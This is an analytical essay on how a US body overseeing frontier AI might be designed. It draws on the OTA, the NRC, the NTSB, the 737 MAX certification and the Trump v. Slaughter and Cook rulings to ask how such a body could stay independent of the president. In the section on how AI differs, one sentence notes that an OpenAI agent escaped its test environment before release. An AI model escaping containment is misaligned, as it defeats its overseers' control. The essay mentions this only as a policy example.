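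In the latest attempt, four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill on 29 October 2026 to create a Congressional Office of Technology. Two of them, Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer, also sponsor the main House bills on frontier AI. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists from universities or industry for up to a year. But Will (2026) noted in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the bill specifies no funding and that Congress had about two months left to pass it.

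The two-week limit addresses the complaint about speed and might create the regular users that OTA lacked. But it leaves little time for the panels and outside reviews that led both parties to trust OTA's work, so the office would probably need to produce slower studies as well as quick answers. Borrowed staff are also a problem when the subject is AI, because someone on leave from a developer would be advising Congress on how to regulate a future employer.

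### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and nobody may operate a commercial reactor without its licence. It opened in 1975, after Congress broke up an older commission that had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has a milder version of the same conflict.

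Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission think it has made reactors safe mainly by preventing their construction. In Executive Order 14300, published in the Federal Register (2025), President Trump wrote that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but that only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) blames an "overly risk-averse culture".

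The commission cannot be the only cause of this collapse. Between 2012 and 2018 it licensed 14 new reactors at eight sites, but utilities finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owners of two other licensed reactors, in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. High construction costs, cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand also discouraged utilities.

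The licence count also leaves out designs that nobody submitted because the process looked too slow or expensive. NuScale, which develops small reactors, applied for approval of its first design at the end of 2016 and got final certification in January 2023. A company with less money might not have tried. So the critics are probably right that the NRC made new designs more expensive, even though removing it would not have produced another hundred reactors.

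However, no accident at an American commercial reactor has caused a known radiation death among the public. The worst, a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, released little radiation. It is hard to tell how much of this record is due to the commission, because operators have their own reasons to prevent accidents that could destroy an expensive plant.

The commission has also been too lenient at times. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but agreed to a delay of several weeks. The commission's inspector general later concluded that a wish to save the owner money had heavily influenced that decision. A regulator can be hard on new designs while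 going easy on plants that already have customers and revenue. An AI regulator could likewise delay a newcomer's first model but hesitate to withdraw one that millions of people use.

Reform has come quickly in the past two years. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required the commission to review applications more efficiently, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Trump's order went further, requiring a complete rewrite of the rules within 18 months and setting deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for decisions on keeping old ones running, according to POWER Magazine.

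The commission then made several changes in 2026:

- In March it finished a licensing framework for advanced reactors, more than a year before its legal deadline, as Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported.
- By early July it had proposed a wider overhaul of licensing, which runs to 553 pages (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).
- In October it set schedules meant to finish most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months. Hearings had often taken years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).
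- In November it narrowed the reviews that its scientific advisory committee carries out.

No reactor has yet gone from application to operation under any of these rules, so nobody knows yet whether they reduce delay without reducing safety. They do weaken the claim that a licensing regulator cannot speed up. But the commission acted under pressure from Congress and the White House. It had little reason to hurry before that, because the public blames officials for an accident but few people notice when a company doesn't build a reactor.

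### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena records and take charge of a crash site, but it cannot write rules, fine airlines or ground aircraft. Its five members serve fixed, staggered terms, and no more than three may belong to the same political party.

Congress moved the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's own regulators. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #61* describes this separation as an advantage over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which investigates incidents that its own rules or inspections may have contributed to. The SAFE AI Act would create the same problem by making one centre responsible for both testing and regulating AI models. If the centre passed a model that later did serious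 damage, a separate investigator would be better placed to find out why.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gets its influence from publicity. It puts the facts it gathers in a public file and debates its findings in open meetings. The Transportation Department must reply in writing to each recommendation within 90 days and explain any refusal. The NTSB has long reported that regulators, companies and others adopt more than 80% of its recommendations.

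That share is impressive for a body that can only make recommendations, but it overstates the board's influence because it ignores how long changes took and counts small ones the same as expensive ones. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board began calling for automatic systems to stop trains before a crash. Congress did not require them until 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them only in 2020. Recommendations seem to work much better when the fix is cheap or the public is angry than when an industry would have to pay a lot.

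Companies take part in NTSB investigations through the party system. The board has around 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 in other kinds of transport, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. Because it could not do this alone, it invites airlines, manufacturers and unions to supply people who understand the equipment. The FAA has a right to join. These parties help only with gathering facts, under the board's supervision. They may not send lawyers or insurers, and courts may not admit the board's final report as evidence.

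Salon (1999) objected that the companies most likely to face lawsuits help investigators look for the cause of a crash. After TWA Flight 800 exploded near New York in 1996, for example, Boeing told investigators it had no studies on whether vapour in the centre fuel tank could ignite. Investigators later learned that Boeing had held back a study of the problem in military versions of the same aircraft.

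The board asked RAND, a research organisation, to examine the system. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* found that it "works well under most circumstances", despite conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation. RAND also treated poor training, equipment and facilities as serious threats, which suggests that the board relied on companies more than it needed to because it had too little expertise of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* later raised the concern that industry figures were lobbying officials over the scope and wording of findings.

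Much of this design would suit AI. Developers' engineers know their models best, so an investigator would want their help but would not want them writing the conclusions. Evidence would be harder to get. Airliners must carry flight recorders, which investigators can read without the airline's help, whereas the records of what a model did are on its developer's computers. An AI board would need a law specifying which records developers must keep and for how long. Without one, it could repeat the TWA 800 experience and never find out.

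### The FAA and the 737 MAX

The FAA must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, but it has never had enough engineers to check every component. Since 1958 the law has let it delegate some of this work to private individuals, many of them manufacturers' employees. The FAA originally chose these people itself, and they answered to its engineers. Under a programme it created in 2005, approved companies choose and manage them.

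Delegating certification work to aircraft manufacturers has a respectable safety record. No American passenger airline had a major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, a period when manufacturers did much of that work. Manufacturers also employ most of the people who understand a new aircraft design, just as AI developers employ most of the people who understand a new AI system.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

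Investigations by the House Transportation Committee, the Transportation Department's inspector general and an international panel of regulators all identified the FAA's failure to properly understand MCAS as central. Boeing had presented MCAS as a small change to an existing system and later made it more powerful without fully informing the agency's engineers. By November 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

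The House committee's final report, from September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. The pilot called the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react in four seconds, and it did not tell the FAA about the test. Some Boeing employees to whom the FAA had delegated authority knew about the test. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the respondents with such authority said they had felt undue pressure.

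The FAA made serious mistakes of its own. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed within five months.

The inspector general and the international panel reached conclusions similar to the House report's about the FAA's poor grasp of MCAS. Their agreement matters because Democratic staff wrote the House report, so a sceptic might discount its harsher judgments. In January 2020, however, a separate committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary judged the delegation system to be sound and recommended keeping it, with improvements.

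Congress took roughly that view in a law it passed in December 2020. The law kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each company employee who exercises its authority, made it illegal for companies to interfere with those employees, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final certificates for new MAX aircraft, a job the agency had reclaimed in 2019.

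The party system and delegation both depend on company engineers. In an NTSB investigation, these engineers help establish the facts and public officials draw the conclusions, while under delegation, the manufacturer's employees can decide that a design meets the rules. The private auditors in several AI bills would not be the developer's own staff, but auditors whom developers choose and pay may feel some of the pressure that Boeing's employees described. Whoever does the testing, the government needs enough engineers of its own to notice when someone has left out something important.

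### Where AI differs

AI moves much faster than any of these industries. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came out a month apart. An 18-month licensing decision is quick for a reactor that may run for 60 years, but an AI developer would usually have replaced its model before a review that long ended. OTA's reports would have arrived just as late. A regulator could avoid some of this delay by licensing the developer and its safety procedures, as Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal suggested in 2023, and checking individual models more briefly. The NTSB reduces delay in another way, since it can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes an investigation.

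There is also no agreed measure of whether an AI model is safe. Aircraft designers aim to keep the chance of a catastrophic system failure below about one in a billion per flight hour. The NRC judges reactors partly by the estimated yearly chance of damage to the core. These numbers can mislead, as Boeing's assumption about pilots did, but they give engineers a specific figure to dispute. An official who blocks an AI model has no comparable figure to cite, so a company could more easily portray the decision as political, and that claim would be harder to disprove.

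Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a modest staff could keep evaluators at every one of them. But having so few companies also makes the regulator's relationship with each one closer and more fragile. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, and the House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. An AI regulator's staff might also have few places to work after leaving. AI investigators would have far fewer cases to learn from than the NTSB, which had thousands of accidents a year, and many of those cases would be unlike earlier ones.

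A frontier model can do damage before it reaches customers, as happened when OpenAI's agent escaped its test environment. Aviation and nuclear law already cover the period before sale. A manufacturer needs the FAA's permission before a prototype's first test flight, and a reactor's owner needs a licence before starting it up. Among the AI bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to these rules because it would require tests before internal use. A law that applied only from public release would give an AI regulator less authority over experimental models than the FAA has over experimental aircraft.

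## Can the law protect such a body from the president?

The law mostly cannot protect a body that regulates AI developers from the president. The Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that a president can dismiss the members of a commission that makes and enforces rules for private companies, even if Congress has fixed their terms and limited the grounds for removal. Congress can probably still protect a body that only advises or investigates, especially one that works for Congress itself. Licensing therefore has some of the weakest legal protection, although it attracts the most pressure.

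### The protection that lasted from 1935

The old protection came from *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 Supreme Court case. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative Republican on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in 1933 to replace him with someone friendlier to the New Deal. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt alleged none of these. Humphrey died before the case was over, and the Court ruled unanimously for his estate.

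Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, a case about a postmaster, the Court had held that presidents may freely remove the executive officials they appoint. The justices said the FTC was different because its work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". In their view, its members filled in the details of laws and judged cases, and so used no executive power.

Congress went on to create dozens of agencies on this model. Many combined fixed terms and party caps with for-cause protection, which lets the president remove a member only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct. That protection supports the other features, since a seven-year term means little if the president can end it at any time. These agencies were never fully independent, because presidents usually choose the chair and influence the budget. But a president who wanted different votes generally had to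 wait for a vacancy.

The Court began to narrow the protection in 2010. In 2020 it struck down for-cause protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Three justices, including Chief Justice John Roberts, suggested that Congress could solve the problem by replacing the director with a multimember commission. By 2026 that solution was no longer available.

### The end of for-cause protection

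In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse either of misconduct but told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Trump himself had nominated Slaughter in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously. He has dismissed dozens of protected officials since returning to office, and members of at least eight agencies have sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

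A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended the order and then ruled against her 6–3. Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, who must rely on others to use it and so must be able to dismiss them. He rejected the "quasi" labels from the 1935 ruling. An agency that "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties, he wrote, "exercises executive power". The FTC did this by writing binding rules, judging alleged violations in its own hearings, and suing companies in federal court.

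Most serious proposals for an AI regulator include at least one of these powers. Sunstein's commission would have more than one, so the president could almost certainly remove its members at will. If Congress gave them for-cause protection anyway, a court would probably strike down that clause and leave the rest of the law in force, as the Supreme Court has done before. The president would then control a powerful regulator that Congress had meant to be independent.

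Congress would struggle to take the power back. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, pointed out that Congress can delegate a power by simple majority but may need two-thirds of both chambers to recover it, because presidents tend to veto bills that weaken them. Congress could write an AI law under which the regulator's powers lapse if a court strikes down its protection from the president, but a successful lawsuit could then leave developers without a regulator.

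Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that no clause of the Constitution gives presidents unlimited power to remove officials, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had settled the question by creating protected commissions since 1887. She also warned that a president can get around a limit on party seats by firing every commissioner from the other party. The FTC's membership supports her point, since the agency had only two members left when the Court ruled.

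### The case for presidential control

Defenders of the ruling start with accountability to voters. When officials use power badly, Roberts wrote, people should know whom to blame "and whom to fire". Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, objects that protected commissioners could set policy and bring enforcement actions affecting millions of people with "no meaningful check on their power". Roberts added that such commissioners never escaped politics, and that once freed from the president, they often became more dependent on the members of Congress who oversee them.

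This argument is strong when applied to licensing. Suppose a protected commission blocked a model that could have sped up drug research, or approved one that then helped someone shut down a power grid. Voters could not remove its members, and the president could truthfully say that he had no control over the decision.

The argument is weaker for testing and investigation. Voters can judge a president's decision to release a model only if they know what the testers found, and a president who can fire the testers has some control over what voters learn. Sotomayor made a broader version of this objection, citing early American fears that officials who depend on one person for their jobs would flatter that person.

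Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but worried about its effects. He wrote that a business out of favour with the White House might fend off one agency's investigation, but asked whether it could also survive a new rule from a second agency and a prosecution from a third. AI developers face this risk. The Commerce Department controls their exports, the FTC polices their treatment of consumers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees those that sell shares to the public. The president can now expect all three to follow his priorities.

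Gorsuch would return lawmaking to Congress and the judging of private disputes to the courts. If more justices come to share his view, an AI law that lets an official block any model that seems too dangerous, without defining "dangerous", could be challenged for giving the official too much power. Letting the president fire the official without cause would not fix that problem.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

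In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He accused her of making false statements on mortgage documents before she took office, which she denies. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day as *Slaughter*, five of the Supreme Court's nine justices let her stay in her job while she fights the dismissal. They held that the president had to explain the evidence to her and give her a chance to respond, and that a social media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet this requirement.

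The majority also held that the Federal Reserve's for-cause protection is constitutional. Roberts based this on history, because he saw the Federal Reserve as a successor to the two national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Congress left those banks largely under directors who answered to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury Secretary, believed that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin a bank's credit. Justice Brett Kavanaugh added that leaving the Federal Reserve's status in doubt could destabilise the economy.

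Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, found the two rulings in "serious tension". If every agency that enforces a law against private parties must answer to the president, it is hard to see why the Federal Reserve, which can seek heavy penalties from banks, should be exempt. She asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it, and whether other exceptions might exist. She objected mainly that the Court had decided a question the government had expressly declined to raise, and did not argue that the Federal Reserve's protection was invalid.

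Barrett's criticism seems logically right. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh joined both majorities, so which bodies are protected now depends heavily on how two justices read the history of banking.

### Which designs remain?

| Design | Jobs it could lawfully do | Protection from the president |
|---|---|---|
| Commission whose members serve at will, with a presidential promise | All five | Political only |
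| Commission with strict voting rules | All five | Partial: the president could stop it acting more easily than direct it |
| Body in the legislative branch | Advise, investigate, recommend standards, test models it can obtain | Good if Congress picks and removes its head |
| Purely advisory board | Advise and recommend standards | Good outside the executive branch, poor inside it |
| Board that only investigates and reports | Investigate and advise; perhaps test | Uncertain |
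| Court or tribunal | Decide disputes over licences and blocks | Strong for life-tenured judges, uncertain for others |
| Board modelled on the Federal Reserve | All five, if the president can dismiss its members | Probably none |

The removal rule would not apply to a private standards body, but other rules would limit how much public power Congress may give it.

### A commission that the president can dismiss

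*Slaughter* does not stop Congress from creating a five-member AI commission and giving it all five jobs. But its members would have no legal protection from removal, only the presidential promise that Sunstein suggests. Sunstein would also have the commission consult the Secretaries of Defense and State in some cases, which is sensible for a technology with military uses but would bring the commission closer to the White House.

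There is some evidence that an unenforceable norm can work. The law that created the SEC has no for-cause clause, but presidents and courts acted for decades as if it did. Gorsuch noted that the omission generally made little practical difference before *Slaughter*. But that norm developed when the Supreme Court approved of independent commissions. A president who broke a promise to an AI commission could now reply that the Constitution entitles him to choose his own subordinates, and the Court would agree.

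Voting rules might offer more protection. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still set a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present for an agency to act. Congress could also require more than a bare majority for decisions. If no party could hold more than three of five seats, and every decision needed four votes, the president's party would need at least one vote from outside the party to decide anything.

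A president could respond by firing the two members from the other party. The remaining three would then be unable to act, and what happened next would depend on the default:

- If developers needed the commission's approval before releasing a model, the firings would hold up every release, including those of companies the president liked. That would be a good reason to fill the seats again.
- If developers could release models unless the commission objected, the firings would end oversight until new members arrived.

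Voting rules therefore protect a licensing system much better than one based on objections or emergency orders. Even in a licensing system, the president could nominate more agreeable people from the other party, subject to Senate approval. A four-vote rule would also slow the commission down, which is dangerous when a model is already doing damage.

### A body that works for Congress

Congress can put an office beyond the president's control by making it part of the legislative branch, but the office then cannot enforce the law. In the main precedent, *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), determine budget cuts that the president had to carry out. Congress could remove the Comptroller General, and the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive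 power.

A body that only gives advice or finds facts is in a different position. Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, and he cited an earlier case that treated investigative and informative powers as an aid to lawmaking. *The End of the Independent Agency*, by the law firm Sidley, concludes that Congress can still protect GAO.

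A congressional AI office could therefore study models, hold hearings and publish recommended standards, which agencies or states could choose to make binding. It could demand records if Congress gave it subpoena power, as it once did for OTA. Congress barred OTA from operating laboratories but need not repeat that ban, so a new office could employ engineers and test any model that a developer lent it.

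Compulsory testing is a harder case. Requiring a developer to submit one model, to inform a bill Congress is writing, resembles an ordinary legislative inquiry. Permanently requiring every developer to submit each new model before release looks more like a mandate on private parties, and a court might rule that only an executive agency can enforce it.

Trump's firing of Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, has led to a court case about how far the legislative branch extends. Her office is part of the Library of Congress. In September 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington let her keep working while she challenged the dismissal (D.C. Circuit, 2025). Judge Florence Pan wrote that the Register belongs to the legislative branch and that only the Librarian of Congress can remove her. According to SCOTUSblog, Judge Justin Walker disagreed and described the Library as part of the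 executive branch. The administration also treats the Library as part of the executive branch for constitutional purposes in the Department of Justice's *Reply in Support of Application for Stay* (2025).

On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused for now to let the administration remove Perlmutter. Its two-sentence order did not settle whether the president can remove officials in the Library, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026).

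The dispute shows the risk of letting the president choose who leads such a body. Presidents nominate the Librarian of Congress, and Trump tried to install Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, as acting Librarian. OTA was less exposed because its board of legislators hired the director. An AI office modeled on OTA would be about as safe from the president as a public body can be, but it would still need Congress to keep funding it and others to act on its findings.

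### Advisers and investigators

A purely advisory board raises the fewest legal problems because it has no power over anyone. But if it belongs to the executive branch, the president can probably dismiss its members and can certainly ignore them. If Congress instead creates the board to advise Congress, party leaders can choose the members directly.

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that congressional leaders may not appoint officials who enforce the law, such as regulators. An AI commission with ten members chosen by each party, like the one in the lapsed 2023 bill, is therefore lawful only while it just studies issues and makes recommendations. Congress could not later give it licensing powers without changing how its members are appointed.

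The position of a board that investigates accidents is less clear. Sidley's lawyers think Congress can probably still protect boards that only investigate and report, such as the Chemical Safety Board, which studies industrial disasters. But Sotomayor listed that board among those the ruling may bring under the president's control. Much could depend on whether a board can compel companies to provide evidence. If an AI accident board could force a developer to hand over its logs, the government would argue that the board was enforcing the law against a private party. The board's lawyers would answer that gathering facts is different from punishing anyone, and that the FTC lost because it did both. The board's argument seems the better one, but no court has had to choose between the two since *Slaughter*.

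### Judges

Roberts left open whether Congress may protect judges on specialised "non-Article III" courts such as the Tax Court, who lack the life tenure that Article III of the Constitution gives ordinary federal judges. In 1958 the Supreme Court upheld the independence of a commission that only decided compensation claims from the Second World War.

The president may be able to remove the members of an agency that mostly decides cases, even if its work resembles a court's. The D.C. Circuit held in December 2025 that the president may freely remove members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which mainly hears federal employees' appeals. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to review a former member's case, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

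Ordinary federal judges would be a surer choice, since Congress can remove them only by impeachment. A law could require the Commerce Secretary to convince a judge before blocking a model for more than a few days. Under such a law, Anthropic could have contested the evidence in court in June. This would also fit the Supreme Court's recent preference for courts over agencies. In 2024 the Court held that the SEC must go before a jury to seek penalties for fraud, and fines imposed by an AI commission could face the same objection.

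Judges can only rule on cases that someone brings. They cannot write safety standards, run a testing laboratory or start an investigation. If the Secretary ignored a dangerous model, a judge would have nothing to decide. Judicial review would protect companies from an overreaching president much better than it would protect the public from a passive one.

### A Federal Reserve for AI

The Federal Reserve is an attractive model because its governors serve 14-year terms and Congress does not control its budget. Hamilton's reasoning also applies quite well here. If people suspect that the White House can change a safety test, they may distrust even an honest result.

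But the Court's exception rests on more than that reasoning. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far and suggests that the justices might look for founding-era equivalents before allowing another. Early Congresses had no equivalent of an AI regulator. The closest match for a testing board may be the Mint Board of 1792, which checked the quality of the nation's coins and included the Chief Justice. Sotomayor cited it as an early example of independence, but Roberts replied that most of its members were Cabinet secretaries and that the president could have removed the Chief Justice from the board.

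Giving AI oversight to the Federal Reserve itself would probably fail too. In a footnote to the *Cook* ruling, the majority declined to suggest that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

### CAISSI and the White House

The only public tester of frontier models already has a problem with independence. Officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press report of 8 November based on unnamed sources (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

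This reporting line was possible without *Slaughter*, because CAISSI's leaders never had a commissioner's protection against removal. It also has an innocent explanation, since White House offices handled the restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June and needed to know what the testers had found. The reporting line is not evidence that anyone changed a test result.

The informality is still a concern. When a Commerce Secretary overrules the centre, a named official is responsible for the decision. If a White House aide phones to ask for a softer conclusion, there may be no record, and outsiders cannot tell the aide's judgment from the scientists'. That also undermines the accountability Roberts valued, because voters cannot blame a president for an instruction they never hear about.

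*Slaughter* may matter more for the scientists than for their leaders. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling was broad enough to give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. That goes further than the Court did, since Roberts did not address civil servants and a precedent from 1886 still lets Congress protect some lower-ranking officers. But the administration has separately moved to remove ordinary civil-service protection from tens of thousands of positions by classifying them as policy-related. If testers' jobs were among them, their superiors could dismiss them for an unwelcome finding.

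Congress could provide modest protection without restricting the president's power to remove the director. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. A law could require CAISSI to publish its test methods in advance, release its results by a fixed date with only security-sensitive details removed, and record in writing any change requested by someone outside the centre. The president could still dismiss the director, but would find it harder to suppress a result without anyone noticing.

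## Do members from both parties make decisions less partisan?

There is little evidence that members from both parties make a board's decisions less partisan, though they do give it a wider range of views. Presidents now fill the other party's seats with real opponents, who tend to vote with their own side. When the board splits evenly, the rule for ties can matter more than who the members are. Mixed membership has worked best on bodies that establish facts and give advice, such as the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001.

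### Party caps, terms and voting rules

A party cap usually limits each party to a bare majority of the seats. *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) reports that more than half of the federal government's multimember agencies have one. The practice dates to at least 1882, when Congress created a five-member commission to keep polygamists out of Utah's elections and allowed no more than three members from one party.

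A cap does not force a president to appoint anyone from the other party. The president can give the remaining seats to friendly independents or leave them empty. Presidents have rarely used independents this way. Feinstein and Hemel found only seven independents among 216 appointments to seats that the president's own party could not fill, and most of the seven leaned towards the other party.

The Commission on Civil Rights has eight members and no regulatory power, and no more than four members may belong to the same party. In 2003 and 2004, two of its Republicans re-registered as independents, which let President George W. Bush appoint two more Republicans. The Justice Department advised that only the sitting members' party affiliation on the day of an appointment counted. An AI law could close this loophole by counting any party a member had belonged to in the previous five years.

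Staggered terms expire in different years, so a new president inherits a predecessor's appointees. A cap on members from one party stops a president from taking every seat, but it can also help a new president gain a majority sooner. Suppose a five-member board loses one member each June, and the last president, from the other party, served eight years. Without a cap, the new president could inherit five opponents and would need three Junes to replace a majority. With a cap, there would be at most three opponents, so replacing one of them would be enough.

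Congress can also let party leaders choose the members, though only for bodies that advise or investigate. It can give the parties equal numbers, as on the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. Or it can require a quorum, or more than a bare majority of votes, before the board acts.

Party caps have survived two court challenges, but only because the judges could not tell whether the president would have chosen different people without them. Some scholars argue that a cap is unconstitutional when the law also protects members from dismissal, because the president then cannot remove political opponents. *Slaughter* ended that protection for most regulators, so caps are probably now less likely to be struck down, but also less useful.

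### Presidents now appoint real opponents

The traditional complaint about caps was that presidents chose people who belonged to the other party in name only. For example, James Quello, a Democrat whom President Nixon appointed to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had given $1,100 to Nixon's re-election campaign.

Feinstein and Hemel tested whether this was still common. They used campaign donations to place 578 appointees to 23 agencies on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative). The gap between the average appointee from the president's party and the average appointee from the other party was 0.8 points under President Carter and grew with every president after him, reaching 1.9 under President Obama. Between 2000 and 2014, Democrats appointed by Republican presidents had almost the same views as those appointed by Democratic presidents.

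Feinstein and Hemel consider a shortage of liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats to appoint a more likely reason for the gap than the Senate demanding genuine opponents. If the Senate were the cause, the gap should have been widest when the president's rivals controlled it, but they found no such pattern. Donations are an imperfect guide to beliefs because someone who wants a job may give strategically, but it is hard to see why that would produce such a steady trend.

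These opponents also stay in their seats. Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, studied 12 commissions from President Harding to George W. Bush. After a change of party in the White House, the president's party took 13 to 14 months on average to gain a majority, though they had expected turnover to give new presidents quick control. Commissioners from the opposition left about four months before their terms ended, compared with about 11 months for those from the president's party.

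The Senate also increasingly confirms nominees in pairs, one from each party. Devins and Lewis cite work by Daniel Ho, who found that the share of nominees confirmed within two days of each other rose from 24% before 1980 to 48% afterwards. Pairing protects the minority's seats, but a dispute over one nominee can then leave two seats empty.

### Does a mixed board decide differently?

Board members who really do represent opposing parties may still vote on party lines. Ho analysed roughly 100,000 votes by 46 FCC commissioners between 1965 and 2006 and found that party strongly predicted how they voted, whichever party's president had appointed them. President Reagan's appointees changed how the National Labor Relations Board ruled, even though custom keeps a partisan balance there. The board ruled against employers about 80% of the time under the three previous presidents and about half the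 time under Reagan.

Devins and Lewis conclude that polarisation delays a president's control of a commission and then strengthens it. Commissioners from the other party stay in their seats, but once the president's party has a majority, its members rarely go against the party. The delay is well documented, but Devins and Lewis call their evidence for the loyalty "more impressionistic". Part of that evidence is a count of court briefs in which an agency openly contradicted the government's chief Supreme Court lawyer. They found only a handful in the 1970s and none among 157 cases from 1995 to 2004.

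The best evidence that mixing parties helps comes from courts. Studies of federal appeals panels, which usually have three judges, found that judges voted less along party lines when a panel included appointees of both parties. A plausible reason from psychology is that people who already agree tend to become more extreme after talking to one another, because they hear few opposing arguments and want the group's approval.

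It is unclear how far this applies to a regulator. Appeals judges have life tenure and don't need to please a president, while commissioners may want another term or a better job from their party. But opposing views moderate a group more when it faces a problem for the first time than when its members have argued about it for years. A new AI board therefore has a better chance of moderation than a labour board, for example, at least until its members' positions become fixed.

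A minority-party member can be useful even without changing a vote, because a published dissent alerts Congress and the courts to a possible problem. On an AI board, the most valuable dissent might show that the majority ignored the board's own testers. To write one, the member would need a few technical staff of their own and full access to test results.

Later work is less encouraging about independent agencies in general. Devins and Lewis returned to the subject with surveys of 554 political appointees and 4,776 career executives, taken under Obama in 2014 and Trump in 2020. According to Jotwell, a website where law professors review scholarship, they looked for the expertise, political insulation and stable policy that independent agencies are supposed to provide. They found little sign that party balance, staggered terms or protection from removal produced these benefits. The surveys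 measured officials' opinions, not their decisions, but the results were similar under two very different presidents. Devins (2026) argues in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies* that political bargaining matters more than an agency's legal design.

### The Federal Trade Commission without Democrats

The FTC shows that a party cap does little to keep a body bipartisan when seats are empty. When the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the commission's two Democrats, the only members left were two Republicans, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). With the other three seats vacant, the commission still complied with the cap.

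Within days of the ruling, the FTC issued a policy statement on AI. The commission asserted that its founding law could override some state AI laws, though it acknowledged that the law does not expressly say so. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) notes that the statement closely follows the administration's wider AI agenda, including an order against "woke AI" in government.

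With a full commission, three Republicans could have outvoted two Democrats and issued the same statement. But the Democrats could have published a dissent explaining the legal objections, which would have helped a state that wanted to challenge it. A law could bar a board from making major decisions unless at least one member from each party is in office, but a president could then block those decisions by leaving the minority party's seats empty.

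### The Federal Election Commission without a quorum

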